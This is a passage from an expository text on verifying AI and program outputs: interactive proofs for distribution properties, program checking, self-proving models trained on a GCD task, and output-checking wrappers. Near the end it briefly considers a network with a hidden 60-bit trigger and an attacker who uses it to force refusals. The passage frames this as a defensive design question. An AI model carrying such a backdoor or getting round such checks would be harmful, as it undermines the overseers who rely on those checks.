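A developer might also make claims about the input distribution itself, such as how many different kinds of request a service receives. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) gives a two-message proof for claims about an unknown distribution over N items. It covers any property that stays the same when the items are renamed, such as the number of items that occur or the distance from a uniform distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier needs √N samples and the honest prover needs N. For ten billion items, the verifier needs about 100,000 samples and the prover about ten billion. The prover does little more work than it would need to find the answer. In earlier protocols, its running time was more than polynomial.

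Properties that depend on which item is which are harder to verify. The protocol in *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* needs about D + N^0.99 samples, where N is the number of items and D is the depth of a circuit that decides the property. With ten billion items, N^0.99 is about eight billion, so the verifier saves only a fifth of the samples, even before logarithmic factors. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) covers a wide range of properties, but its arguments rely on a hash function. Goldreich and Rothblum show in *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* that, for some properties, the honest prover can also use fewer samples than it would need to learn the distribution.

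### Checking each answer

All these results concern averages over a distribution, so they are little help to a user who needs to know whether a particular answer is right. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checking*, which tests each answer as the program produces it instead of verifying the program itself.

A checker receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to compute a function f. It can run P on x and on other inputs of its choice. If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts. If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability, whatever P outputs on other inputs. If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

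Freivalds's test for matrix products is a checker that needs only the answer itself. Others have to question the program. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose P reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, and the checker wants to test this:

1. It secretly picks G or H at random and renames the points of that graph at random.
2. It asks P whether the renamed graph is isomorphic to G.
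3. It rejects unless P says "yes" when it picked G and "no" when it picked H.

If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program always passes. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph contains no information about which one the checker picked, so P passes each round with probability 1/2. The probability that a wrong answer passes all 20 rounds is about one in a million.

This is an interactive proof in which the program P acts as its own prover. The checker doesn't use P's code, so P could be a neural network, but a network trained only to give answers may be unable to prove them.

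### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to do both. A person writes a verifier for one task and proves that its soundness error is at most s. The model gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's questions about it. The model is *β-self-proving* if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on a random input from a given distribution.

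Soundness guarantees that, for every input and every model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. An honest prover that convinces the verifier on every input must exist, but a trained model will imitate it imperfectly, so its success is measured only on average over inputs. On average, a β-self-proving model convinces the verifier with probability at least β, so its answer is correct with probability at least β − s.

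Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The model outputs the divisor g of a and b, and two integers u and v. The verifier checks that g divides both numbers and that ua + vb = g. For example, for 252 and 198 the model can answer 18 with the integers 4 and −5, because 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The same reasoning applies to every answer that passes the check, so the soundness error is 0.

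They trained a transformer with 6.3 million weights in three ways. *Transcript learning* trains the model on conversations that the verifier accepted, which the honest prover of a doubly-efficient proof can supply. *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* has the model generate its own proofs and updates the weights only when the verifier accepts, so the model must already succeed sometimes in order to learn. *Annotated transcript learning* adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes u and v. The table shows the results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

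| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best model gave a wrong answer for 1.4% of the pairs, and the verifier rejected all of them. It also rejected another 2.6% that had correct answers but incorrect proofs. Almost two-thirds of the rejected answers were correct, so a rejection is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The model proved its answers for some pairs that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than its training examples showed, so annotated training taught it more than copying the steps it had seen.

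The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but not that this saves work, since Euclid's algorithm solves the same task almost instantly. The method would be more useful for tasks where finding an answer is much harder than checking it. Amit and colleagues also had to train the model for one specific task and verifier. They leave a general model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work.

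### What a check guarantees, and what it needs

Checking each output before releasing it can make a universal claim true even if the claim is false for the network alone. The three-input network from the beginning outputs 10 on (1, 0, 1), so "every output is at most 8" is false. Suppose a small program runs the network, releases the output if it is at most 8 and otherwise refuses to answer. Then "every released output is at most 8" is true for all eight inputs, and we can prove it by examining only the small program. The same proof works for a network with billions of weights and a hidden 60-bit trigger, because it doesn't depend on the weights. If the check is randomised, it releases a bad output with probability at most s each time it runs.

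The check needs a property that a program can test from the input, the output and perhaps a proof. For example, a program can test whether a number is a common divisor, whether a formal mathematical proof is valid, or whether a schedule satisfies fixed rules. The soundness of medical advice doesn't qualify unless someone can define it precisely. Self-proving models don't remove this requirement. Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that these models learn to prove results of computations that already have interactive proofs. If the property depends on an expert's judgement, the verifier needs one of the protocols for computations with an oracle, and that protocol's assumptions must hold.

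Someone also has to carry out the check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the check is done correctly. That assumption is reasonable when the checker is a short program, but much less so when it is a tired person reading a long argument.

A perfect check catches bad outputs one at a time, so it doesn't show that the network has none. A million accepted answers in a row give only the sampling bound, which is a failure rate of at most about three in a million, at 95% confidence, on inputs from the same distribution. An attacker who knows the trigger can still make the system refuse to answer at will, and if the model fails on every Welsh prompt, the system will refuse to answer all of them.

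Many users can try something else when a system refuses to answer, but a pilot on a collision course needs advice immediately. The designer of a collision-avoidance system therefore has to add a simpler backup that takes over when the check fails, and prove that the backup gives acceptable advice on every input that might reach it.
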